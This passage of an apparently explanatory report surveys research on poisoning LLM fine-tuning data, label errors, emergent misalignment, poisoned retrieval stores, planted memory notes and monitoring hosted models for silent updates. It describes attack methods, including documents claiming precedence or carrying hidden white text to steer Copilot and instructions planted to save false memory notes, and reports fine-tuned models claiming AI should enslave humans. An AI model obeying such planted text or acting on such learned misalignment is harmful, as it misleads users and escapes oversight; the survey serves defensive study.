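Adjusting all of a model's weights gave an average success rate of 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones. Part of this gap may come from the learning rate, which was ten times lower in the runs that adjusted all the weights. On a hosted service, the provider makes most of these choices. OpenAI has not published the details of how it fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, but Souly and colleagues think it very likely that it used a method like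 LoRA.

This research can also be criticized for using small models. Within the range that Sun and colleagues tested, larger models were no safer, and attacks on the two largest had the highest average success rates. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, but a difference in training method could be the cause. None of these experiments used a current-generation model, so the newest models could be harder or easier to poison.

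### How poisoned records could get in

In these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned examples into the training file themselves. A real attacker would first need a way to insert them, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less for fine-tuning data than for text from the web.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested an attacker with much less access. In one of their settings, a provider runs a chatbot, saves the conversations and later fine-tunes a model on them. The attacker is an ordinary user who can type questions but does not write the answers. The attacker tries to make the fine-tuned model reveal other users' questions.

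The poisoned conversations had a weaker effect than examples the attacker had written in full. With 100 poisoned records among 5,040 clean ones, one model reproduced 3.49% of the other users' mathematics questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38% without poisoning and 8.44% when the attacker could submit both questions and answers. Results varied across other models and data, but the hosted attack nearly always increased the leakage.

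So an attacker may not need permission to edit a file. If a company saves live requests and answers for later fine-tuning, as one Microsoft feature allows, anyone whose messages reach the assistant can contribute to its training data. However, Furukawa and Oprea simulated collecting the data rather than attacking a real service, and they did not try to skew a recommendation. Skewing one would probably be harder for an attacker who cannot write the answers, because the assistant would first have to give the skewed answers itself.

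### Wrong labels without an attacker

Almost every archive already contains some faulty records, so nobody has to insert them. The experiment closest to ordinary office work is in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, by two Intel researchers, Khan and Misri (2026). They used 2,818 examples to train a small model to make choices such as which department should handle a support ticket or how urgent it is. They then replaced some of the correct labels with wrong ones, trained the model again and tested it on 1,065 examples whose labels they had left alone.

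The model trained on the original file was right 86.9% of the time. Replacing 10% of the labels at random changed accuracy by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error, although a loss of up to 1.7 points remains possible. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points with 20% wrong labels and by 8.7 points with 40%.

In another run, Khan and Misri made the mistakes plausible by always replacing a label with the wrong option that the model was already most likely to confuse with it. Replacing 20% of the labels this way lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random mistakes did. The resulting model was about as accurate as one trained on only a fifth of the original file.

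Unlike the random mistakes, the plausible ones resembled the right answer and were all wrong in the same direction. Khan and Misri could not tell which difference mattered more. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) hints that the shared direction matters, though its evidence comes from examples in a model's prompt rather than its training data. Replacing the labels of three such examples with different wrong labels reduced accuracy by 11.4 points, but giving all three the same wrong label reduced it by 38.2 points.

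Many faults in company data are consistent in this way. The software migration that swaps days and months in Alder's delivery dates repeatedly makes deliveries look late, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes are more likely to make some look late and others early. A company that knows only its overall error rate therefore doesn't know how much harm the errors will do.

Khan and Misri's figures mostly come from single training runs, and a language model generated all the training and test examples and their labels. They had a second language model check the test labels, and it disagreed with 3.5% of them. If the training labels were wrong at the same rate, the errors would lower scores by an estimated 0.1 to 1.3 points. Real tickets with human labels could give different results.

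Mistakes in the training answers do more harm than mistakes in the wording of the inputs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the two in three small or older models on three tasks: judging whether reviews are positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating. For one model, flipping 20% of the review labels reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 90.7%, and flipping 40% reduced it to 57.7%, not far above guessing. Another model still reached 85.1% with 40% flipped. Random typing errors in about a tenth of the words of the affected inputs made almost no difference for any model.

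A few of the figures vary erratically as the share of wrong labels rises, so small differences between them mean little. The harmless typing errors, such as "delviery", left the text readable. A swapped date is a different kind of input error because it looks correct but changes the meaning.

### Wrong advice in larger hosted models

In business use, a fine-tuned model often writes advice instead of choosing a label. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on files of 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the answers were wrong. They then gave each model about 100 new questions from the same field and had another language model grade the answers. For training files with obviously wrong answers, the percentage of new answers graded poor or dangerous was:

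| Wrong answers in the training file | Code | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o before fine-tuning) | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 57% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 84% | 90% |

In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on data with up to a quarter of the answers wrong gave hardly more bad advice than before fine-tuning. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that even 10% wrong answers cause "a dramatic drop" in performance. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and so has an interest in customers worrying about data quality.

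One result seems to support the conclusion of Ouyang and colleagues, but wrong answers in the training file are an unlikely cause of it. The number of finance answers graded excellent fell from 89 with the original GPT-4o to 16 after fine-tuning on a file with 10% wrong answers, and most of the rest were graded good. The number was almost the same with 25% wrong answers (14) and with 50% (17). Fine-tuning itself may have made the answers plainer. Comparing these models with one fine-tuned only on correct answers would have shown whether it did, but Ouyang and colleagues compared them with the original GPT-4o.

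The grades can also miss faults. An answer can be good by a general standard and still favour one supplier over another, and 100 questions are too few to reliably reveal a fault that affects one case in several hundred.

### Broad effects of narrow training

Training on bad examples can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave disturbing answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans and recommendations of illegal acts. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, compared with none from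 the original model. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. This suggests that the flawed code alone did not cause the behavior. Betley and colleagues think it matters what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, because an assistant that inserts a flaw into a user's code without saying so looks malicious.

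The effect was almost absent in weaker models but rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, the most recent model tested. It was also stronger when models were asked to answer in a format similar to the training examples. This is a reason to be careful about results from small open models, since a fault that barely appears in them may be common in a more capable model.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the effect of training on ordinary wrong advice instead of thousands of deliberately insecure programs, which a company is unlikely to compile. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training on wrong answers from any of the fields led to broad misbehaviour. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars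 suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than absurd ones.

Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect examples, keeping the total at 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, the threshold was 75%. Ouyang and colleagues, who also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, found higher thresholds. Their finance models misbehaved on unrelated questions only when at least 75% of the answers were wrong, and their code models never did. The two groups used different training examples and test questions, so the threshold is not a fixed property of the model.

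These shares are probably far higher than the error rate in most company archives. Wang and colleagues saw no misbehaviour in the answers to their questions below the 25% threshold, but they found that a pattern inside the model linked to the misbehaviour had already become more active when 5% of the examples were bad. Customers of a hosted model cannot check for this pattern.

Further training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost entirely stopped the model trained on insecure code from misbehaving, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to remove.

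Language models wrote most of the bad examples in these experiments, which may partly explain the effect. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written text, broad misbehaviour appeared only in models that had also become slightly incoherent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely related to the misbehaviour and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same content did. The machine authorship or the question-and-answer format could explain the difference, because both changed at once.

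Training data written by an AI model can also carry a problem that nobody would find by reading it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers could still become misaligned. A company that uses an AI system to write fine-tuning examples therefore needs to know which model wrote them, in addition to proofreading them.

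The distributor's file falls between the cases that researchers have tested. Experienced buyers chose the scores, which makes the file more like the human-written text that caused little trouble. But each example pairs a request with an answer, as in the files that did cause broad misbehaviour. If the distributor later adds another thousand reviews written by a hosted model, its file will become more like the ones that caused misbehaviour.

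## Experiments on poisoned document stores and assistant memory

One false document in a retrieval system's store can be enough to change an answer, without the attacker influencing any training. Researchers have measured how often this happens, though mostly with encyclopedia passages and exam questions rather than company files. The results depend heavily on how the system is built and what the model reads alongside the false document.

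### How a passage reaches the answer

Before anyone asks a question, retrieval software cuts each document into passages, often of about a hundred words. A small model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When someone asks a question, the software computes the question's embedding and picks the closest passages, typically five or ten. Many systems then use a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and keeps the best matches for the prompt.

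None of these steps checks whether a passage is true. A forged letter about cracked Alder valves matches a question about the valves' quality at least as well as a genuine inspection report does.

A false passage changes an answer only if the software selects it from the store and the model then adopts its claim despite the other passages and what the model learned in training. Some defences act on the selection stage, for example by filtering out suspicious passages, and others change how the model weighs the passages it receives. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the other. *StaleBench* (2026) tested retrieval from stores that contain several versions of the same fact. In one comparison, a method that nearly doubled how often the current version came first led to worse answers than the method it was meant to improve.

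Ordinary processing can also defeat an attack. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three published attacks that tune a whole document to match a question. When software split these documents into short passages, the best passage typically kept only about a third of the original match, too little to reliably get past a reranker. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed to work passage by passage kept about 80%. They conclude that tests without splitting and reranking give an unrealistic picture of the risk. However, the forged letter might be short enough to avoid being split.

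### One false passage in four system designs

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured both stages for four retrieval system designs. The experiment used 921 factual questions and about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, Korn added one passage that supported a chosen wrong answer. All four systems used the same model, GPT-5-mini.

In plain retrieval, the model answers from the ten best-matching passages. In agentic search, the model chooses its own search terms and can search again. In the debate design, ten copies of the model read one passage each and discuss their answers over several rounds, and then another copy writes the final answer. In recursive reading, the model receives every passage from the articles the search returned, usually about 2,600 in total, and writes small programs to sort and compare them.

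Korn tested two kinds of false passage, both written by a language model. The plain kind stated the wrong answer in the style of an encyclopedia. The adversarial kind also repeated the question, so that the search would find it, and dismissed the right answer as outdated. Korn uses the plain passages to represent the outdated or mistaken files that companies accumulate even when no one attacks them.

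| | Plain retrieval | Agentic search | Debate | Recursive reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without a false passage | 92.0% | 92.4% | 56.6% | 91.5% |
| Attack success, adversarial passage | 81.9% | 43.8% | 45.5% | 24.4% |
| Attack success, plain passage | 30.7% | 9.4% | 28.0% | 16.1% |
| Attack success, plain passage, when retrieved | 49.3% | 14.9% | 44.7% | 16.1% |

The success rates cover only questions that a system answered correctly without a false passage. Even the plain passage, with no tricks in it, overturned about half of these answers in plain retrieval when the search found it.

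The search found nearly every adversarial passage but only about 62% of the plain ones, except in recursive reading, which took in about 95% of the plain ones. To see how much this mattered, Korn compared the two kinds on questions where the search had found both. In plain retrieval, the adversarial passage succeeded about 50 percentage points more often overall. Korn attributes 32 of these points to its wording and 18 to the search finding it more often. In agentic search, the wording accounted for 30 points of a 34-point gap. In the debate design, the wording made no measurable difference, perhaps because the discussion filtered out the claims about outdated sources.

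The debate design also worked poorly when none of the passages were false. It gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions, usually listing several possibilities without choosing one. A purchasing assistant with this problem would leave the buyer to score about two in five suppliers by hand. Korn's version differs from the original design, which performed better in its inventors' tests, so a more faithful copy might give definite answers more often.

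The success rates seem to include many answers that offered the false claim next to the right one without choosing between them. Counting only wrong answers changes the ranking. With the adversarial passage in the store, plain retrieval gave a wrong answer to 668 of the 921 questions, agentic search to 270, recursive reading to 269 and the debate design to 14. By this measure, agentic search did about as well as recursive reading, and it took 11 seconds for a typical question instead of 80. However, its mistakes may be harder to spot, because at least 63% of its wrong answers repeated some of the adversarial passage's language about outdated sources, compared with 34% for plain retrieval, which would have given users a plausible reason for the wrong answer.

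Korn worked alone and tested one underlying model on one collection of questions, most of them with short answers. The study includes only questions for which the search had found a correct passage, so a correct passage was always available alongside the false one. Recursive reading gave the model about 260 times as many passages as plain retrieval did. Korn could not tell whether the model did better with recursive reading because it compared passages more carefully or because the false passage was such a small part of what it read.

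The automated judge, also a language model, agreed with human labels on 86.5% of a sample of 384 answers. But only half of the answers it classified as pointing out the contradiction actually did so. After correcting for this, Korn estimates that the systems pointed out the contradiction in only about 3% to 11% of their answers to adversarial passages.

GPT-5-mini had probably learned many of the Wikipedia facts in training, which may have helped it resist the false passages. It could not have learned how many Alder valves failed inspection last month, so attacks might succeed more often with company records.

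### Other attacks and defences

Some earlier experiments made the attacker's task much easier. Korn cites PoisonedRAG, an influential attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Its standard test let the attacker add five passages per question to a system that retrieved only five. If the poisoned passages fill the whole context, the test shows whether a model follows its documents, but not whether it can weigh conflicting ones.

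More recent attacks can succeed with one document. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) disguised false claims as news. Each document mentioned the old answer, described invented events that had overturned it, and cited authorities that supposedly accepted the new one. The attack succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, depending on the question set and which of four small open models answered. But the search stage was unusually easy, because for two of the three question sets Lu and colleagues searched only 115 to 200 genuine passages instead of the millions in the full collections. Their figures are therefore better evidence about whether models adopt a false claim than about whether a search would find it. Claims of this form could be especially hard to reject in business, where suppliers do change their prices and factories.

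Some defences filter out passages that contain unusual text or resemble one another too closely. Others have the model compare the passages with each other or with its own knowledge. RobustRAG gets separate answers from separate groups of passages and combines them, much as Levine and Feizi's method combines the votes of its sub-models. It can likewise guarantee an answer against a limited number of poisoned passages.

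In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on questions from two full Wikipedia collections. Their attack added several false passages in different styles, one of which cast doubt on the evidence for the right answer. It did at least as well as earlier attacks in most tests, with the largest gains against defences that look for contradictions or for clusters of similar passages. A stricter filter might catch more poisoned passages but could also discard genuine ones, so the evaluation of the defence *GuardRAG* (2026) counts both.

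### Outdated and mistaken documents

Most company archives probably contain many more outdated documents than forged ones. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or the policies of online platforms. They first asked models about each case without any documents. When a model answered correctly, they asked again and added one document with the old guidance, taken from an official source.

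The old document overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% of those from a Qwen model, in samples of about 50 questions each. When Ahmed and colleagues also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A company might well give its assistant an instruction like this so that it relies on company policy rather than general knowledge. More capable models can make the same mistake. One outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

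Dates on the documents helped surprisingly little. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old guidance and changed only the stated date of the question, so that the guidance was still valid in one version and out of date in the other, but this had little effect on the answers. When the prompt included the date the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. On a price list, "valid until 30 June" may therefore be more useful to an assistant than the date of issue.

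Ranking newer documents higher in the search reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. When the dates were wrong, this ranking could favour the outdated document.

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, compared several kinds of mistake. They had a language model turn exam questions from 57 subjects into short reference articles and write faulty versions of each. They then tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get 25% right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

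| | No documents | Correct documents | Documents with a wrong answer | Mixed store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 52% | 82% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 100% | 50% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 100% | 30% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 99% | 27% | 75% |

With correct documents, the five models performed almost equally well. When every document gave a wrong answer, all of them did worse than with no documents, and the differences between them were large. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly without documents than Claude Opus 4.6 but was far more easily misled. A company therefore cannot use a model's general knowledge, or a trial with only correct documents, to judge how well the model handles false ones.

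About 79% of the passages retrieved from the mixed store were faulty in some way, but most models did far better than when every document gave a wrong answer. Some passages were correct, and some of the faulty ones still contained the right answer. As Huber's model would suggest, the forged letter would do the most harm if the store held little else about Alder's quality.

Mistyped figures had little effect, and the models answered 88% to 97% of the questions correctly. But the documents with mistyped figures still identified the correct option, so this finding does not apply to Alder's swapped delivery dates, where the mistyped figure is the evidence. Yang, Ma and Du also warn that their synthetic documents are suited to comparing models and kinds of mistake, not to predicting how often a real system would fail.

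### Tests with office software

None of these experiments used a real company's documents. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested retrieval on program-generated company rules about topics such as parental leave and travel expenses.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial office assistant, Copilot for Microsoft 365, on the files of a fictional clothing firm. In the scenario, a saleswoman writes a false report that jacket sales have fallen. The report alone did not deceive users because Copilot, when asked about jacket sales, described both the false report and the genuine one, pointed out that they disagreed, and linked to both. The links would also help someone trace a bad answer to its source document.

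The attack worked after the false report included a sentence stating that it took precedence over other documents. Copilot then left out the genuine report. Other wording stopped Copilot from citing its sources. A file could still alter Copilot's answers after it was deleted, so removing a bad document may not end its influence immediately.

These demonstrations did not measure a success rate, and Microsoft has changed Copilot since 2024. Hidden instructions can still be a problem, though. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* describes a researcher who used invisible white text in a Word file to make Copilot alter a draft and copy the hidden text into it. The researcher could still reproduce this after Microsoft introduced two countermeasures.

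The distributor's assistant may be more vulnerable to a plain false document than Copilot was, because it combines conflicting reports into a single supplier score, whereas a written summary can present them side by side. The buyer will not see the conflict unless the short justification mentions it.

### Planted notes in assistant memory

An attack on memory requires an extra step, because the assistant must first save the false information as a note. Microsoft (2026) calls this AI memory poisoning and has recorded attempts at it outside the laboratory.

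Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings that told an assistant to save a false note about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. They tested six models. When the model decided what to save, they planted between 64% and 99.8% of notes about the user's preferences and beliefs or the assistant's manner. For notes meant to change the assistant's actions, such as how it handles files, the success rate ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4. Notes that served a commercial interest were among the easiest to plant.

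The researchers then tested such notes in new conversations. When the topic was related, a separate model that managed the memory retrieved the planted note 90% to 98% of the time. Once the note was in the prompt, it influenced 42% to 89% of the conversations. On unrelated topics, the model retrieved the note at most 18% of the time, and the note rarely had any influence. A false note that the user prefers Birch would therefore mainly affect questions about valve suppliers, where it would look like an ordinary preference.

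Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three live web assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these figures do not show how often an untested attack would succeed. Stricter instructions about what to save blocked nearly all attacks on some models, but on others the researchers could get around the instructions by adapting the attack.

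How long a planted note keeps working depends on the memory software. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems in *MemoryDojo*. They planted one instruction in material that an assistant read during its first task, then gave the assistant further tasks, such as making payments or arranging travel. When all the tasks were of the same kind, the assistant followed the planted instruction in 8% to 21% of the later ones. After they tailored the wording to each memory system, the range was 9% to 46%.

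They also ran series of up to 60 tasks of different kinds. In four of the systems, the effect weakened as the assistant completed more tasks. The fifth, Letta, keeps some notes permanently in the prompt, and its assistant still followed the instruction in about 15% of tasks after more than 30 had passed.

Harmless material already in memory gave some protection. When the assistant started with notes from about 50 earlier conversations, it followed the instruction in at most about 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With another system, Memora, it still followed the instruction at least once in 45% of the task series. A company that checked only a few tasks from each series could easily miss this.

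Deleting the original note may not be enough. In all five systems, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues found copies of the planted instruction in notes from later tasks. This can happen when an assistant follows the instruction and then saves a record of what it did. *MemoryGraft* (2025) planted false examples of successful work and reported that the effect lasts until someone cleans or rebuilds the memory.

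Automatically merging, updating and deleting notes does not reliably stop these attacks either. *MemPoison* (2026) tested planted notes after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the software made such changes, and the attack still usually worked. Merging also reduced the assistant's accuracy from 93% to 81%, mainly because the summaries distorted the original notes.

According to the United Nations University, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot let a web page plant notes in the assistant's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The notes remained after users changed their password or switched devices, and the only reliable way to remove them was to review and reset the memory by hand. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2026, and this particular attack did not affect the business version.

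## Measurements of hosted models that change after release

In the experiments on document stores and memory, researchers kept the model fixed and changed what it read. A provider can also change the model, or the software around it, while the customer's data and prompts stay the same. Researchers look for such changes by sending a hosted model the same requests at different times. They have found many, often while the model's name stayed the same, but they can rarely tell what caused a change or whether it made any customer's results worse.

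### Early comparisons

In *Did the Model Change?* (2021), Chen, Cai and colleagues tested commercial services that recognise speech, judge whether a review is positive, or read emotions from faces. In spring 2020 and again a year later, they sent the same 12 labelled datasets to services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies, so any change in accuracy had to come from the services. Accuracy changed by more than 1 percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of service and dataset.

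Most of these changes were between 1 and 3 points, but Google's accuracy on one speech dataset changed by more than 20. An update could also improve accuracy on some data and reduce it on other data. Amazon's service became better at judging three sets of reviews and worse at judging a fourth. IBM's speech service became 7 points less accurate on recordings of spoken digits, partly because it more often mistook "four" for "five". An overall accuracy figure does not reveal that mistake, which would matter to a company that takes orders by telephone.

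In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with instructions to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In a coding test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and solved the problem fell from 52% to 10%.

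Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. In the essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a model may still have an ability that it no longer shows in response to a particular prompt. They also noted that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 non-prime numbers, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none, so both were mostly guessing.

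The figures above come from the revised study, which uses equal numbers of primes and non-primes and still shows a large drop. The choice of non-primes probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, which removed easy cases such as even numbers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou chose their non-primes at random, and the March version correctly classified about 70% of them.

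Much of the drop came from GPT-4 no longer following the instruction to think step by step. In March it wrote out several hundred characters of working for a typical number, but in June it usually just answered yes or no. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The June version also put formatting marks around the programs it wrote, which stopped them from running. After Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs were correct, compared with 52% of the March ones.

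GPT-4 had therefore become better at these programming problems but less useful in software that ran its answers automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such a change can break a customer's product even if the model can still do the task. The distributor's purchasing system, for instance, might fail if the model began writing "Score: 78 out of 100" where it used to write "78". Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

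The study shows how much an update can change a model's answers. The June version of GPT-3.5 gave a different answer from the March version to 27% of the questions in an opinion survey. Asking the same version twice changed only 2.8% of the answers for March and 7.0% for June, which indicates how much of the 27% was ordinary random variation. The study does not show that OpenAI made a silent update, since the company offered the two versions separately under different dates.

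### Tracking a model by a single token

To catch a silent update, someone has to keep testing the same model name. That can be expensive. One project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a method that costs cents a year. (An API is the programming interface through which a customer's software reaches a hosted model.)

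A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These log probabilities can reveal changes in the model that don't show in the text. If the probability of the likeliest token fell from 60% to 55%, the model would usually still write the same token, but the log probability would move from −0.51 to −0.60.

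The researchers send the prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. They repeat this several times, because the values fluctuate even if nobody has changed the model. Providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The researchers average each token's log probability over the repetitions, do the same at a later date, and calculate the typical difference:

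S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) ÷ n

Here a₁ is the first token's average in the earlier round, b₁ is its average in the later round, and n is the number of tokens. If a token is missing from one response, the researchers give it the lowest value in that response.

A permutation test then checks whether S is larger than chance would explain. A program repeatedly pools the responses from both rounds, splits them at random into two groups of the original size, and recalculates S. If the model has not changed, S for the real split into earlier and later responses should be similar to S for the random splits. If only 2 of 1,000 random splits give an S at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.002, which is strong evidence of a change.

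To compare the accuracy of their method with that of two others, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They altered the models by training them further, deleting some weights or adding random noise. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1. The table's costs are for checking one model hourly at GPT-4.1 prices.

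| Method | What it sends | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x", for one token of output | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, for 50 tokens of output each | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for tracking and the algebra test overlap, so tracking may not be more accurate overall. Its clear advantage is its lower cost. It was also much more sensitive to deleted weights. It reliably detected the loss of about 0.1% of a model's weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra test and half for Model Equality Testing. All three methods had trouble detecting small amounts of LoRA fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

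Tracking works only where the provider returns log probabilities. The researchers could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 23% of them returned log probabilities. An endpoint is one model from one provider, so a model offered by two providers counts twice.

### Changes in live services

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They followed some endpoints for only part of that period, and the observations total 42.8 years. They compared each day's responses with the next day's and flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule prevents most false alarms but could miss small or gradual changes.

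The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied greatly between providers. Fireworks AI, which hosts other companies' open models, had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none over a combined 6.9 years, compared with about six expected at the average rate. OpenAI's models were therefore probably more stable than most, although a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year could still have resulted in none.

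Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. Most of the endpoints probably ran such models, so they would account for most changes even if all models changed equally often. But OpenAI and xAI, which served their own models, also had a lower rate, with one suspected change between them in 9.7 years of observation, compared with 36 in 33.1 years for the other eight providers. A customer may choose an open model because its published weights cannot change, but a host can still run it differently or replace it. GPT-4o had a suspected change on Microsoft's Azure, but a dated version tracked at OpenAI did not.

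Nobody has confirmed what happened in these 37 cases. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case at another host, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how software turned the model's output into text.

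A flagged change can come from a broken machine. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time and compares the answers with earlier ones. In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

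In November 2025, the same monitor recorded no change in Kimi K2 at Moonshot, which makes the model, but flagged a change at DeepInfra nearly every time it checked. Leshin and colleagues caution that a host that spreads requests over different machines may always be somewhat unstable, so the frequent alerts at DeepInfra do not necessarily mean that anyone kept altering the model.

None of this monitoring measured whether customers got worse answers. A change large enough to raise an alert might leave every supplier score the same or improve them. The distributor would have to rerun its own fixed test set to find out. A change can also affect customers without raising an alert. For example, if a provider made its model write shorter answers at busy times, the first token might not change. Providers can also disrupt the tests. In September 2025, requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1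 models stopped working through OpenRouter, although they still worked on OpenAI's own service.

### Tracking without log probabilities

The same research group later removed the need for log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first token. The temperature setting controls how randomly tokens are picked, and they set it to zero so that the software should always pick the likeliest one. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the usual small fluctuations are enough to make the output alternate between them. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the same token appears every time.

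To find such prompts, the researchers send random one-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample each of these 50 times as a reference. To check for changes later, they send only five prompts three times each and see whether both answers still appear. On a similar set of altered models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best other method that used only the returned text reached 0.88 and cost $67. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched.

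They also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8 of them, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the difference may mean little because the two studies used different methods and endpoints, and 23 days is a short time.

One of the eight changes has a known cause. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The company had published this in its changelog, but a customer's software would have kept running, and someone who did not read the changelog might have noticed only that the answers were different.

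### Names that point to a changing model

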